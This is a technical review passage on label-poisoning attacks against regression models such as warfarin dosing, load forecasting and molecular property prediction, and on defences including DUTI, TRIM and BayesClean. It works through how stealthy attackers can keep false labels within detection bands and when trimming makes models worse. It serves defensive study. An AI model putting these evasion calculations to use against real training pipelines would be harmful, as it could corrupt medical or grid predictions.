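The evidence for these detectors comes mostly from tests on random or one-sided errors. Tang and colleagues added random noise, and Zhou and colleagues used constant shifts and natural errors. Neither team tested a percentile swap, and the N-LID tests injected new points instead of exchanging existing labels. The swap figures above are calculations, and they suggest that detectors work while the fitted model still roughly follows the true labels but can do worse than random once it follows the false ones. Recent benchmarks don't settle this because they mainly cover classification, and George and colleagues exclude poisoning from theirs.

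Clean reference data can greatly improve detection. In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues flagged a label if its score was unusually high relative to a reference set. With a shift of 3 and clean training and reference data, the method found 72% of the false labels in a new sample. When 10% of the training and reference labels were also false, it found 5%.

Few organisations have enough verified labels to train a model. Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018), in *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*, designed a method called DUTI that needs only a small trusted set. It looks for the smallest changes to the training labels that would make the refitted model predict the trusted labels correctly. For regression with squared error, it chooses the changes δ that minimise

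(1/m) Σ cⱼ(ỹⱼ − f(x̃ⱼ))² + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ + δᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + (γ/n) Σ |δᵢ|,

where f is the model fitted to the changed labels yᵢ + δᵢ. The first sum covers the m trusted examples, with cⱼ for the analyst's confidence in each. The second makes the changed labels consistent with the model, and the third keeps most of the changes at zero.

DUTI starts with a large γ, which allows only a few changes, and halves it repeatedly. It ranks labels that change earlier as more suspicious and breaks ties by the size of the change. It stops once the number of suspects exceeds the analyst's inspection budget. Each δᵢ also provides a suggested correction. For kernel ridge regression, which can fit curves, the problem is convex and has a single solution for each γ.

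In the ten-point example, two trusted labels are enough to identify the false ones. After two swaps, the smallest total change that puts all ten points on one line is 18, but it alters the six true labels to fit y = 11 − x. If the analyst knows that the correct labels at x = 1 and x = 10 are 1 and 10, the line must be y = x. The total change is then 32, and it restores exactly the four false labels.

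An analyst who fears a percentile swap should verify examples at both extremes of the features. The swap barely affects predictions for examples with average features, so trusted labels for those examples would agree with the poisoned model and would not help detect the attack. Zhang and colleagues argue that systematic errors are much harder to find than outliers because the data look self-consistent, so they use outside information. They knew of no public collection with recorded errors and their corrections, so they tested DUTI by simulating errors in real datasets.

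### Checking each source

False labels often share an origin. In the medical example of Jagielski and colleagues, they come from a few compromised devices. Grouping records by contributor, device or date can expose a pattern that is too weak to see in single labels. George and colleagues note that detectors can help identify unreliable or malicious annotators.

The obvious check is the average residual of each source. It finds a constant shift, but misses a swap, because exchanging labels within one source leaves their average unchanged. A better check has three steps:

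1. Fit the model to all the other sources.
2. Predict the labels of the source in question.
3. Fit a line to its recorded labels as a function of those predictions.

An honest source should give a slope near 1 and a constant near 0. If a source swaps the top and bottom 5% of its own labels, the slope falls to about 0.12, under the same assumptions as before. With 200 records and features that explain 80% of the variance, an honest source's slope would usually lie within 0.07 of 1, so a slope of 0.12 would clearly stand out. If the source supplied a tenth of the dataset, the swap would make only 1% of all labels false.

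The check works only if most of the other sources have not been tampered with. A vulnerability in one manufacturer's sensors could affect many devices at once, in which case an analyst would have to group records by manufacturer. An unusual slope can also have an innocent cause, such as a different measuring instrument. An analyst can run the same test by date, comparing records with a model fitted to earlier ones, but a real change in prices or patients can look like an attack.

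In federated learning, the central server receives each participant's model updates but not the labels. Simonov tested a defence called FoolsGold, which reduces the weight of participants whose updates are suspiciously similar to each other. It worked against backdoor attacks on regression except when there was only one attacker, probably because there was no second attacker with similar updates.

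### Removing, relabelling and remeasuring

Deleting every suspected label takes little effort, but it discards many true labels when precision is low. In the earlier example with 1% of labels altered, the analyst would delete 495 true labels to remove 90 false ones.

Replacing a suspect label with the model's prediction adds no information. If the analyst deletes the suspects, refits by least squares and then fills in the predictions, the relabeled examples lie exactly on the fitted model, so including them does not change it. They only make the dataset look larger and less noisy than it is.

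*Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) describes a method that gives an example the most common label among its nearest neighbours if a large enough share of them agree. In tests on three classification tasks with 100 training examples each, an attacker who flipped 20% of the labels multiplied the error by 2.8 to 6.0 when there was no defence. Relabelling brought the error close to its clean level, but slightly reduced accuracy when there was no attack. The method also needed a small trusted set for choosing the number of neighbours. The equivalent for regression would be to replace a suspect label with the median of its neighbours' labels, which would pull genuine extremes towards ordinary values.

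A percentile swap can be repaired better than by deletion, because the true values are still in the dataset. If the analyst has correctly identified the swapped labels, they can reassign them so that their order matches the refitted model's predictions. In the ten-point example, this restores every label exactly. In a large dataset with normally distributed labels and a 5% swap, even returning the labels to the correct end of the range in random order gives 99% of the true least-squares slope, compared with 89% after deletion. But if the suspected labels are actually true, reassigning them creates false ones, so the analyst should first confirm a few of the swaps from original records.

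Remeasurement is the safest repair when it is possible. Pickler and colleagues assume perfect relabelling in their benchmark, which isolates detection quality but omits the cost and errors of a real second measurement. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that further training on corrected data reduced test errors by 33.8% in one medical image classification example.

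An analyst should also remeasure some records chosen at random, because masking cannot affect a random sample. If 200 such records contain no false labels, the poisoning rate is below 1.5% with 95% confidence. The sample can then serve as the trusted set for DUTI or for a ranking by influence.

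## Tests against attackers who avoid detection

An analyst who finds a few false labels may discard the whole training set, or every record from the same source, which also removes the false labels that nobody had noticed. This gives an attacker a reason to make many small changes instead of a few large ones, even though each small change does less damage.

Researchers studied this problem earlier in classification. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, found that many existing attacks failed against common data filters because they were not designed to evade them. Their own attacks, which were built to pass the filters, raised the test error of a spam detector from 3% to 24% by adding 3% false examples.

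The main evidence for regression comes from the 2026 study by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues. Its attack and its defence, BayesClean, date back to Carnerero Cano's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Indiscriminate data poisoning against supervised learning*.

### Weighing damage against risk

The attacker in the 2026 study changes features and labels together, and tries to maximise

ω · damage − (1 − ω) · risk.

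Damage is the trained model's MSE on clean validation data. The risk of detection depends on where the false points lie relative to a model fitted to clean data. The weight ω sets how much damage matters to the attacker relative to this risk. At ω = 1 only damage counts, and at ω = 0.1 the attacker cares mostly about staying hidden.

If the clean model has a typical residual of σ and a single false point has a residual of r under that model, the risk is proportional to (r² − σ²)². It is lowest when the point lies σ from the clean model's prediction. Such a point looks ordinary, because about 32% of true points lie farther away if the errors are normally distributed.

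A percentile swap is conspicuous by this measure. If an attacker swaps the top and bottom 5% of normally distributed labels, and the features explain 80% of the label variance, the swapped labels lie about 8σ from the clean predictions on average, so anyone with a clean model would notice them.

### The 2026 comparison

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues replaced up to 45% of the training examples with false ones and averaged the results over ten random splits of each dataset. They attacked linear regression on all four datasets below and a neural network with two hidden layers on the first two.

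| Dataset | Training examples | Features | Trusted examples given to DUTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 3,361 | 88 | 101 |
| Heart disease | 1,599 | 28 | 48 |
| Boston house prices | 253 | 13 | 8 |
| Appliance energy use | 9,868 | 16 | 296 |

They scored each defence by the percentage by which it reduced the test error of the undefended model. A score of 50% means that the defence halved the error, and a negative score means that the model would have been better off without it. They present the scores as graphs and describe these patterns for linear regression:

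| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Huber regression | Poor at every setting of ω, except on the appliance data |
| TRIM, SEVER and Proda | Mostly good at low poisoning rates, worse at high ones |
| DUTI | Good, except on Boston house prices |
| BayesClean | Similar to the others at low rates when ω = 1, better than most above roughly 20% to 30% |

Some defences were harmful even against the attacker who ignored the risk of detection. At ω = 1, they helped only at poisoning rates below about 15% and raised the error at higher rates. At ω = 0.1, most defences made the model worse than no defence. Without a defence, the neural network had a larger error than linear regression, and the defences generally helped it less.

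The settings explain part of this. TRIM, SEVER and Proda take the fraction of examples to remove as an input, and the researchers set it to 40% at every poisoning rate. At that setting, a defence discards at least a third of the true examples when 10% of the data is false, and cannot remove all the false ones when 45% is. The comparison did not include iTrim, which estimates the poisoning rate from the data. DUTI may have failed on Boston house prices because it had only eight trusted examples for a model with 13 features.

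A negative score at ω = 0.1 also needs careful interpretation, because the attack does less damage there. A defence can increase a small error by a large percentage and still leave a usable model.

### Why trimming can be worse than nothing

Trimming assumes that false points have larger residuals than true ones. Carnerero Cano calls the number of false points at which the two groups have the same mean error the "poisonability" of a model. In the ten-point example, the mean absolute residual after one swap is 4.58 for the swapped labels and 1.96 for the true labels. After two swaps, the means are 1.70 and 2.36, so the number of false points exceeds the model's poisonability.

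Small label changes can pass a residual-based test at almost any poisoning rate. Suppose a very large dataset has normal errors with standard deviation σ. An attacker picks a fifth of the labels at random and sets each one to σ above the clean prediction, leaving the features alone. Least squares then raises every prediction by 0.20σ. The false labels lie 0.8σ above the new fit, and 43% of the true labels lie farther from it than that.

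Even when given the correct poisoning rate, TRIM drops only points with true labels. Most of these lie below the fit, so refitting raises the predictions further.

| Method | Rise in every prediction | Rise in MSE on true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares, no defence | 0.20σ | 4% |
| Least absolute deviations | 0.32σ | 10% |
| TRIM with the correct rate | 0.44σ | 20% |

These calculations cover one simple label-only attack, but they agree with an artificial example in the 2026 study. When Carnerero-Cano and colleagues merely limited how extreme the false points could be, TRIM rejected several true points and no false ones, and the model it produced was farther from the clean model than the undefended model was.

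Adding false examples can make an attack easier to find. *Pick your Poison* (2023) studied backdoors in image classifiers. In one attack on ImageNet, a larger dose of false examples raised the attack's effectiveness from 0.03 to 0.93 and its detectability from 0.57 to 0.96. The detectors in that study search the trained model for a trigger, which becomes easier to find as the model learns it better. Trimming, by contrast, compares each example with a fit that the false examples have already moved.

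### How BayesClean works

BayesClean replaces the guessed poisoning rate with a band around each prediction. It uses Bayesian linear regression, which treats the weights as uncertain and gives each prediction a variance as well as a value:

s²(x) = v + xᵀΣx.

Here v is the estimated variance of the noise in the labels, and Σ describes the remaining uncertainty about the weights. The method has four steps:

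1. Fit the Bayesian model to all the data, and estimate v from the same data.
2. Calculate the prediction μ(x) and its standard deviation s(x) for every training example.
3. Accept examples whose labels lie within c₁s of the prediction, flag those between c₁s and c₂s for inspection, and reject those farther away.
4. Train the final model on the accepted examples.

The printed rule compares |y| with |μ + c₁s|. This must be a misprint for a rule that uses the distance between the label and the prediction. With a prediction of −2 and s = 1, the printed rule would reject a label that equals the prediction.

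False points that disagree with the true ones increase the residuals, which raises v and widens the band. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that this makes the variance a more reliable guide than the residuals alone when many points are false. In an artificial example, TRIM began to miss false points at a poisoning rate of about 24%, although it was given the correct number of false points. BayesClean still filtered them out at 30%.

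However, the band's width varies little between examples. With a weak prior, the term xᵀΣx is roughly v times the example's leverage, which averages 2.6% on the loan data and 5% on Boston house prices. BayesClean therefore resembles a single round of trimming with a cut-off that depends on the noise. Its band is also slightly wider for high-leverage examples, which can do the most harm if they are false.

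BayesClean also requires a choice about how much data to remove. In the tests, the researchers set c₁ to 0.5 and rejected the flagged examples too. If the errors are normally distributed, that discards about 62% of a clean dataset, compared with the 40% that the other defences removed. Part of BayesClean's advantage at high poisoning rates could come from discarding more data. Running TRIM with the same rejection share would test this.

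### BayesClean against label-only attacks

All tests of BayesClean used false points with altered features. In the earlier example, where a fifth of the labels lie σ above the clean prediction, BayesClean with c₁ = 0.5 would remove every false label. But it would keep only the true labels closest to the poisoned fit, about 30% of the dataset, so the refitted predictions would still be 0.18σ too high. This error is much smaller than TRIM's 0.44σ, but barely smaller than the error with no defence.

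BayesClean defends against percentile swaps less well than trimming does. The next table adds BayesClean to the earlier figures for trimming, which assume that the features explain 80% of the label variance. Each number is the fraction of the true slope that remains.

| Share swapped at each end | No defence | BayesClean, c₁ = 0.5 | Trimming the correct share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
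| 10% | −0.30 | 0.07 | 0.80 |

BayesClean removes nearly all the swapped labels in both rows. The slope stays too low because the accepted examples form a narrow band around the wrong line. Trimming refits the line repeatedly, so the line can move away from the first fit and true labels can be accepted again.

With noiseless data, a narrow band can help. After two swaps in the ten-point example, BayesClean accepts only the points at x = 5 and x = 6, and the line through them is the true line. If c₁ is 0.75 instead of 0.5, BayesClean also accepts some of the swapped labels, and the slope falls below −0.9.

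An attacker who changes only labels and wants to stay hidden can do limited damage to a least-squares model. If the attacker alters 20% of the labels, chosen by their features, and keeps each one within σ of the clean prediction, the MSE rises by at most about 12%, assuming normally distributed features and a large dataset. An attacker who also took account of the natural error in each label could slightly more than double that rise. Swapping the top and bottom 10% of labels changes just as many but makes the MSE nearly eight times as large. The stealthy attacks in the 2026 study were less constrained because they could also move the features to positions with high leverage.

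### Prior knowledge as a defence

Fan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A Bayesian Robust Regression Method for Corrupted Data Reconstruction*, tested defences against an attacker who changes only labels but knows the features, the true coefficients and the noise. This attacker makes the false labels agree with a competing linear model. The attacker does not consider the risk of detection, but the false labels reinforce one another, as they do after two swaps in the ten-point example.

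Two defences, TRIP and BRHT, use a rough guess at the coefficients, taken from earlier data or engineering knowledge. TRIP, the simpler one, repeatedly trims and refits as TORRENT does, but each refit also penalises coefficients far from the guess. BRHT also gives every example its own weight. These weights are small while outliers remain, so the guess dominates, and they grow as the fit improves, so the guess matters less.

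The tests used artificial data, with 200 features and 1,000 examples or 100 features and 2,000 examples. They mainly compared TRIP and BRHT with CRR, a hard-thresholding method for random outliers. When the attacker chose labels without seeing the data, CRR was the most accurate and BRHT came close. Against the informed attacker, CRR's error rose rapidly with the share of false labels, while TRIP did well and BRHT did best.

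The guess was typically off by 0.5 per coefficient, while the true coefficients averaged only about 0.07 in size when there were 200 features, so guessing zero for every coefficient would have been closer. The benefit therefore probably came from limiting how far the false labels could move the model, not from the accuracy of the guess.

However, Fan and colleagues gave the guess four times as much weight against the informed attacker as against the uninformed one. A real analyst would not know which kind of attacker to prepare for. They also used least absolute deviations to compute a guess from the corrupted data, but tested it only against the uninformed attacker because the informed one defeats that method. A useful guess must therefore come from data the attacker could not reach.

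### Attackers who know the defence

The attacker in the 2026 study does not know the defence, so the false points were not designed to defeat BayesClean. An attacker who knew c₁ could try to keep false points inside the band, but would have to make smaller changes. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (2025) develops attacks on Bayesian inference in general for an attacker with full knowledge, which is another reason to test BayesClean against such an attacker.

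Recent work on classification leaves a similar gap. *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (2026) tests its defence against label-only attacks, including one that makes a simple attempt to evade it, but not against an attacker who optimises against the defence itself.

A limited search found no independent replication of the 2026 comparison and no later defence tested on the same attack. *A shape-enhanced outlier-detection framework for regression tasks* (2026) describes a newer method that uses the shape as well as the size of residuals to find clustered outliers. It may help against coordinated false labels that lie apart from the true data, but false labels only σ from the clean prediction would be harder to separate because they lie among the true ones.

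## Case studies of regression tasks exposed to label changes

Test errors on rescaled labels don't measure how false labels would affect a patient or a power grid. Two teams have converted their results into doses of a drug, and a third has compared its results with the accuracy that grid operators need. Other researchers have searched laboratory datasets for accidental label errors.

### Warfarin doses

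Warfarin is a blood thinner with a narrow margin of safety. Too much causes bleeding, and too little allows clots to form. To help predict the right dose, a consortium of research centres pooled records of about 5,700 patients. The label is the dose that suited the patient, in milligrams a week. The features include demographic details, the reason for treatment, other medicines and variants of two genes. The 59 contributors each supplied records of about 97 patients on average, or 1.7% of the dataset.

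In 2018, Jagielski and colleagues simulated an attack on this dataset. They injected false patients at a poisoning rate of 20%, choosing both the features and the labels to do the most damage. With about 467 real patients in the training set, that means about 117 false ones. They compared each patient's predicted dose before and after the attack.

| Share of patients | Smallest change in dose, LASSO | Smallest change in dose, ridge |
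|---|---|---|
| 90% | 37.2% | 31.5% |
| 75% | 93.5% | 87.5% |
| 50% | 139.3% | 151.0% |
| 25% | 224.1% | 274.2% |
| 10% | 358.9% | 459.6% |

In their introduction, Jagielski and colleagues say that the doses of 75% of patients changed by 93.49% on average. Their detailed results show that 93.49% is the lower quartile, so those patients' doses changed by at least that much, and by more on average.

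A dose cannot fall by more than 100% without becoming negative. For half the patients, the LASSO prediction must therefore have more than doubled or dropped below zero. Clinicians would probably notice many such predictions, and a simple range check would reject the negative ones.

In 2020, Müller and colleagues simulated a smaller attack using Flip, which falsifies labels but keeps real features. They injected 2% false examples, slightly more than an average contributor's share. The table shows each model's error before and after cleaning with iTrim, and the fall in acceptable doses (those within 20% of the correct dose).

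| Model | Average error, clean data | With 2% false examples | After iTrim | Fall in acceptable doses before iTrim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic net | 8.52 | 11.07 | 8.51 | 21% |
| Huber regression | 8.40 | 8.46 | 8.41 | −1% |
| Kernel ridge regression | 8.41 | 10.98 | 8.41 | 21% |
| LASSO | 8.49 | 11.20 | 8.49 | 22% |
| Neural network | 10.05 | 12.33 | 9.86 | 11% |
| Ridge regression | 8.49 | 10.99 | 8.51 | 22% |
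| Support vector regression | 10.85 | 12.52 | 11.19 | 14% |
| Median | 8.49 | 11.07 | 8.51 | 21% |

After iTrim, the number of acceptable doses was within 3% of its clean level for every model. The falls are relative, so if 45% of patients had acceptable doses before the attack, a 21% fall would leave about 36%.

The attack would be hard to recognise from the error alone. Support vector regression had an error of 10.85 on clean data, almost the same as ridge regression's error on poisoned data. An analyst who saw an error of 11 might conclude that the model was a poor choice.

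Part of the damage may be a general rise in predictions, as in the earlier house-price example. In the 2018 sample, the median predicted dose was 30 milligrams a week, and 90% of predicted doses were at or below 52.5. If the average label were 30 and the permitted maximum 300, for example, enlarging the sample by 2% with low-dose patients labelled with the maximum would raise the average label by about 5 milligrams.

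No patient received a dose from any of these models. Both teams worked entirely with stored records.

### Why the two warfarin results differ

The 2018 attack had ten times the poisoning rate, and it could place false patients at unusual feature values, where they have the most influence on a linear model. The rate is only part of the explanation, because at a poisoning rate of 8% the attack still changed the doses of half the patients by at least 75%.

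The attacker probably gained little from knowing the exact training records. When Jagielski and colleagues created the false patient records from a substitute sample, the test MSE was 9% higher for LASSO and 30% higher for ridge regression than when they used the real training data.

The two studies also measure different things. The 2018 percentages measure how far the predictions moved, while the 2020 errors measure how far they were from the correct dose. For example, if a patient needs 30 milligrams, the clean model predicts 25 and the poisoned model predicts 35, the predicted dose has risen by 40%, but the error is 5 milligrams in both cases. Converting either set of numbers into the other requires the individual predictions.

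The attackers would also need different access. About twelve average contributors would have to cooperate to supply 20% of the records, whereas a single contributor slightly larger than average could supply 2%. However, Müller and colleagues let their attacker pick the most extreme doses from a quarter of the dataset, about 15 times as many patients as an average contributor has. Every false record then had the lowest or highest permitted dose. If these records all came from one contributor, checking each contributor's records separately would expose them immediately.

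### Load records that serve as labels and inputs

Electricity companies forecast demand, which they call load, from past loads, weather and the calendar. Today's recorded load is the label for today's training example and a feature for tomorrow's. An attacker who falsifies only the load column therefore changes features as well as labels.

An attack on load records can be weaker when the records supply both the labels and the inputs of a forecasting model. Suppose a model predicts each day's load as a constant plus 0.9 times the previous day's load. If an attacker adds 100 megawatts to every past record, the labels and inputs rise equally, so the fitted slope stays at 0.9 and the constant rises by only 10 megawatts. Once the model receives true loads again, its forecasts are 10 megawatts too high. If the attacker had changed only the labels, the forecasts would be 100 megawatts too high.

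A percentile swap also does less damage here. If the attacker mirrors the top and bottom 5% of a long record of normally distributed loads about the average, the fitted slope falls from 0.90 to about 0.54. It would have fallen to 0.11 if the inputs had kept their true values. The damage is still serious, since after a day with a load 1,000 megawatts above average, the poisoned model forecasts 540 megawatts above average instead of 900.

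An isolated false record also produces a distinctive pair of residuals. Raising one day's load by 100 megawatts produces a residual of about +100 that day and −90 the next, if the fitted model barely changes. An analyst could search for such pairs. These calculations use a single past load, and a forecast that also uses weather and loads from the previous week would respond differently.

### Attacks on electricity models

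The survey *Data Poisoning* (2024), which covers threats to power grids, describes experiments by Liang and colleagues that come closest to this situation. They falsified the load records in the training data, the temperatures, or both. Load forecasting was vulnerable to all three attacks, even with detectors in place. Because past loads are usually inputs as well as labels, falsifying them doesn't necessarily isolate the effect of false labels.

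The survey also describes an attack on federated learning for load forecasting. Compromised participants sent false model weights to the central server, so they did not need to alter any labels. The researchers proposed finding these participants with spectral clustering, which groups similar items.

Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *Research on Data Poisoning Attack against Smart Grid Cyber–Physical System*, attacked a model that keeps learning as new data arrive. They changed features and left the labels alone. The model predicted the hourly output of a power plant, not customers' load, from temperature, air pressure, humidity and exhaust vacuum. The attack works in four steps:

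1. Store the latest stretch of the data stream.
2. Find the examples that the current model predicts worst.
3. Shift their features in the direction that increases the model's error.
4. Insert the altered examples into the stream.

The experiment compared two versions of this attack with the 2018 optimisation attack, using 1,125 examples. One version altered the examples one at a time, and the other altered a whole batch together. Without an attack, the MSE was 0.0035 on values scaled from 0 to 1.

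| Poisoning rate | 2018 attack | One at a time | In batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.016 | 0.018 | 0.007 |
| 10% | 0.023 | 0.029 | 0.012 |
| 15% | 0.032 | 0.037 | 0.016 |
| 20% | 0.041 | 0.049 | 0.024 |

At a rate of 20%, the batch version took 0.6 seconds and the other two attacks took about 1.9 seconds each. Attacking all 9,568 examples in ten successive parts instead of together halved the total time, from 34.7 to 17.4 seconds, and caused the same average error. In these tests, new examples replaced the old ones in storage, so the results don't show how long false examples would affect a model that keeps older data.

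Zhu and colleagues altered features because they consider this more effective than flipping labels. However, the label-flipping experiments they discuss involve classifiers, where an attacker cannot choose the size of a label change. They assume that the altered examples escape the grid's anomaly detection but did not test a detector.

They also warn that the forecast errors exceed the 5% that grid operators can usually tolerate. They base this claim on a graph of rescaled output, which can exaggerate the percentage. An MSE of 0.049 corresponds to a typical error of 22% of the range between the lowest and highest output. If a plant's output varied between 420 and 500 megawatts, the typical error would be about 18 megawatts, or roughly 4% of its output.

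*Bi-Level Poisoning Attack Model and Countermeasure for Appliance Consumption Data* (2021) reports a larger effect on linear models of household energy use. A poisoning rate of 10% changed the predicted value by up to 287%. The paper's conclusions do not attribute this change to either false labels or false features, so the figure is weak evidence about label-only attacks.

An attacker may be able to distort load forecasts without changing the training data. Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, falsified the temperatures that forecasting models receive from online weather services. They could push load forecasts in either direction without knowing the model. This is a more direct way to distort tomorrow's forecast than corrupting a load history and waiting for the company to retrain its model.

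### Contradictory labels in laboratory data

Drug researchers train regression models on measured properties of molecules, such as solubility. In *Auditing widely used biomolecular benchmarks reveals systematic data inconsistencies*, Schuh, Daniluk and Sieber (2026) examined 51 benchmark configurations, some of which are different splits of the same data. They looked for errors that had arisen without an attacker, including molecules with contradictory labels.

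For regression, Schuh and colleagues counted a conflict when two records of the same molecule had labels at least three standard deviations apart. Two of the three collections of molecular properties contained such conflicts between training and test data, and the third, Polaris, had none. The highest rate of severe conflicts was 0.74%, in the classification dataset ClinTox. They think the likely causes are differences between the original sources and mistakes made while merging them.

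Datasets of drugs paired with proteins were treated separately, because a drug can have different effects on different proteins. When only identical pairs were compared, at most 0.025% had conflicting labels.

The three-deviation rule misses most random errors. If labels are normally distributed and two records of a molecule are labeled at random, their labels differ by three standard deviations or more only 3.4% of the time. The rule is better suited to detecting percentile swaps. Exchanging the top and bottom 5% moves every affected label by at least 3.3 standard deviations, so a swapped label would conflict with an accurate second record of the same molecule. The rule cannot detect a changed label if the molecule appears only once or if the attacker alters all of its records in the same way.

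### Adding noise to the laboratory data

Schuh and colleagues then added errors to 41 datasets, 14 of them for regression. They altered shares of 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100%, and trained random forests, boosted trees and small neural networks. The table gives the average change in root mean squared error (RMSE, the square root of the MSE) for the regression datasets when the altered share was 100%.

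| Change to the training data | Were features or labels false? | Change in RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Add a copy of each example with its label shifted by about three standard deviations, up or down at random | Labels, in injected copies | +6.53 |
| Replace each label with one drawn at random from the training labels | Labels | +4.97 |
| Replace labels with a similar molecule's label, shifted by about three standard deviations | Labels, where a similar molecule existed | +3.61 |
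| Copy the test examples into the training data | Neither | −11.37 |

Graphs show the errors for the smaller shares, and the text gives figures only for the highest share. The averages combine datasets with different units, so a few datasets with large values could dominate them. An increase of 6.53 therefore has no direct meaning for any one property.

The order of the first two rows is surprising. Randomly replacing every label destroys the relation between features and labels, while random shifts up and down should largely cancel out in a simple model with plenty of data. Yet the contradictory copies produced the larger error, which suggests that the models fitted individual false labels too closely, although the mixed units could also produce this order.

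In the last row, copying the test examples into the training data made the models appear far more accurate but did not make them better at predicting new molecules. An organisation with duplicates across its training and test data could therefore mistake a damaged model for a good one.

False labels in the test data can also change which model looks best. Schuh and colleagues kept the trained models fixed and rescored them on test sets with more conflicting labels. In 12 of the 14 datasets where this was possible, the model that originally ranked first stayed first less than half the time.

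### Accidental errors as a background

Schuh and colleagues also analyzed 28 molecular datasets, 12 of them for regression, and found duplicate or conflicting labels in 0.9% of test records. The true share of wrong labels could be higher, because most wrong labels have no second record to check them against, or lower, because some duplicates agree.

Suppose 1% of 10,000 labels are wrong by accident, and an attacker alters another 1%. Even a perfect detector of false labels would flag the 100 accidental errors along with the 100 altered labels. If 5% were wrong by accident, only one in six flagged labels would come from the attacker. Finding false labels is therefore weak evidence of an attack, although correcting them helps whatever their cause.

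The pattern of errors may not show whether they were deliberate either. Accidental errors from merging can be concentrated in one source, just like those of a dishonest contributor. A percentile swap is more suspicious, because few ordinary mistakes exchange the highest and lowest values and leave the middle alone. Reversing a scale, for example, would also change the labels in between. To establish intent, an investigator would need evidence from outside the dataset, such as original laboratory records or a log of who edited the labels.

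### Documented attacks

*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) presents four prominent "real-world" cases of data poisoning. Only one, the 2018 warfarin study, involves regression, and it was a simulation. The other three concern Microsoft's Tay chatbot, manipulation of Wikipedia and the image collection LAION, and the Pravda network, a Russian-linked operation that places misleading content online.

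The four selected cases therefore include no documented attack on the labels of a regression model in use, but so small a selection cannot rule one out. Müller and colleagues write that others have already observed data poisoning in real life, but the two works they cite are studies of attacks on classifiers, one for malware detection and the other for images.

The attack in the warfarin case aimed to increase error across all patients, and the headline results came from a poisoning rate of 20%. Yet Hershkovitz also writes that the case showed the danger of small, targeted changes.

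### What simulations leave out

Simulations on public data assume that the attacker already has access. Müller and colleagues could add any record they liked to the warfarin data, but a real contributor would have to get false patient records past whatever checks the consortium makes. The experiments did not include those checks or the risk of punishment.

These studies also assume a motive. Müller and colleagues suggest malicious medical staff, companies that want to harm a competitor, and people betting that a company's shares will fall. They cite as precedents a German nurse who murdered patients and a man who attacked a football team to profit from its share price. Those crimes show that such motives exist, but neither involved training data. Someone with a financial motive would probably want errors in one direction. Zhu and colleagues point out that forecasting too little demand can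 cause power cuts and forecasting too much can overload the distribution system, yet their attack maximises the squared error regardless of direction.

Detecting an attack is the hardest part to simulate. Experimenters know which examples are false and have the original dataset for comparison, while a real organisation may have neither advantage. But it does see what happens after a prediction. A power company learns the actual load within a day, and a clinician can measure how quickly a patient's blood clots and adjust the dose. Such feedback could expose a badly damaged model quickly, but a small bias might pass for ordinary error for months. None of these simulations measured how long an attack would go unnoticed or how many decisions it would affect in that time.
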